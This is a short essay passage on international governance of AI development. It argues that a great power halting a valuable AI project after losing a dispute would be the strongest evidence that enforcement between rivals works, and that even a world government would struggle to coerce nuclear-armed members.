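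The most convincing evidence that enforcement can work between rivals would be a great power that lost such a dispute and stopped a valuable project within weeks. One such case in AI would be stronger evidence than a dozen successes against small states. If great powers kept ignoring findings against them, enforcement without a world government would still be useful for accidents and weaker countries, but it could not guarantee an end to an AI race. A world government might not solve that problem either. Unless it had first disarmed its most powerful members, it would have to coerce people who still controlled nuclear weapons and would face the same risk of war.
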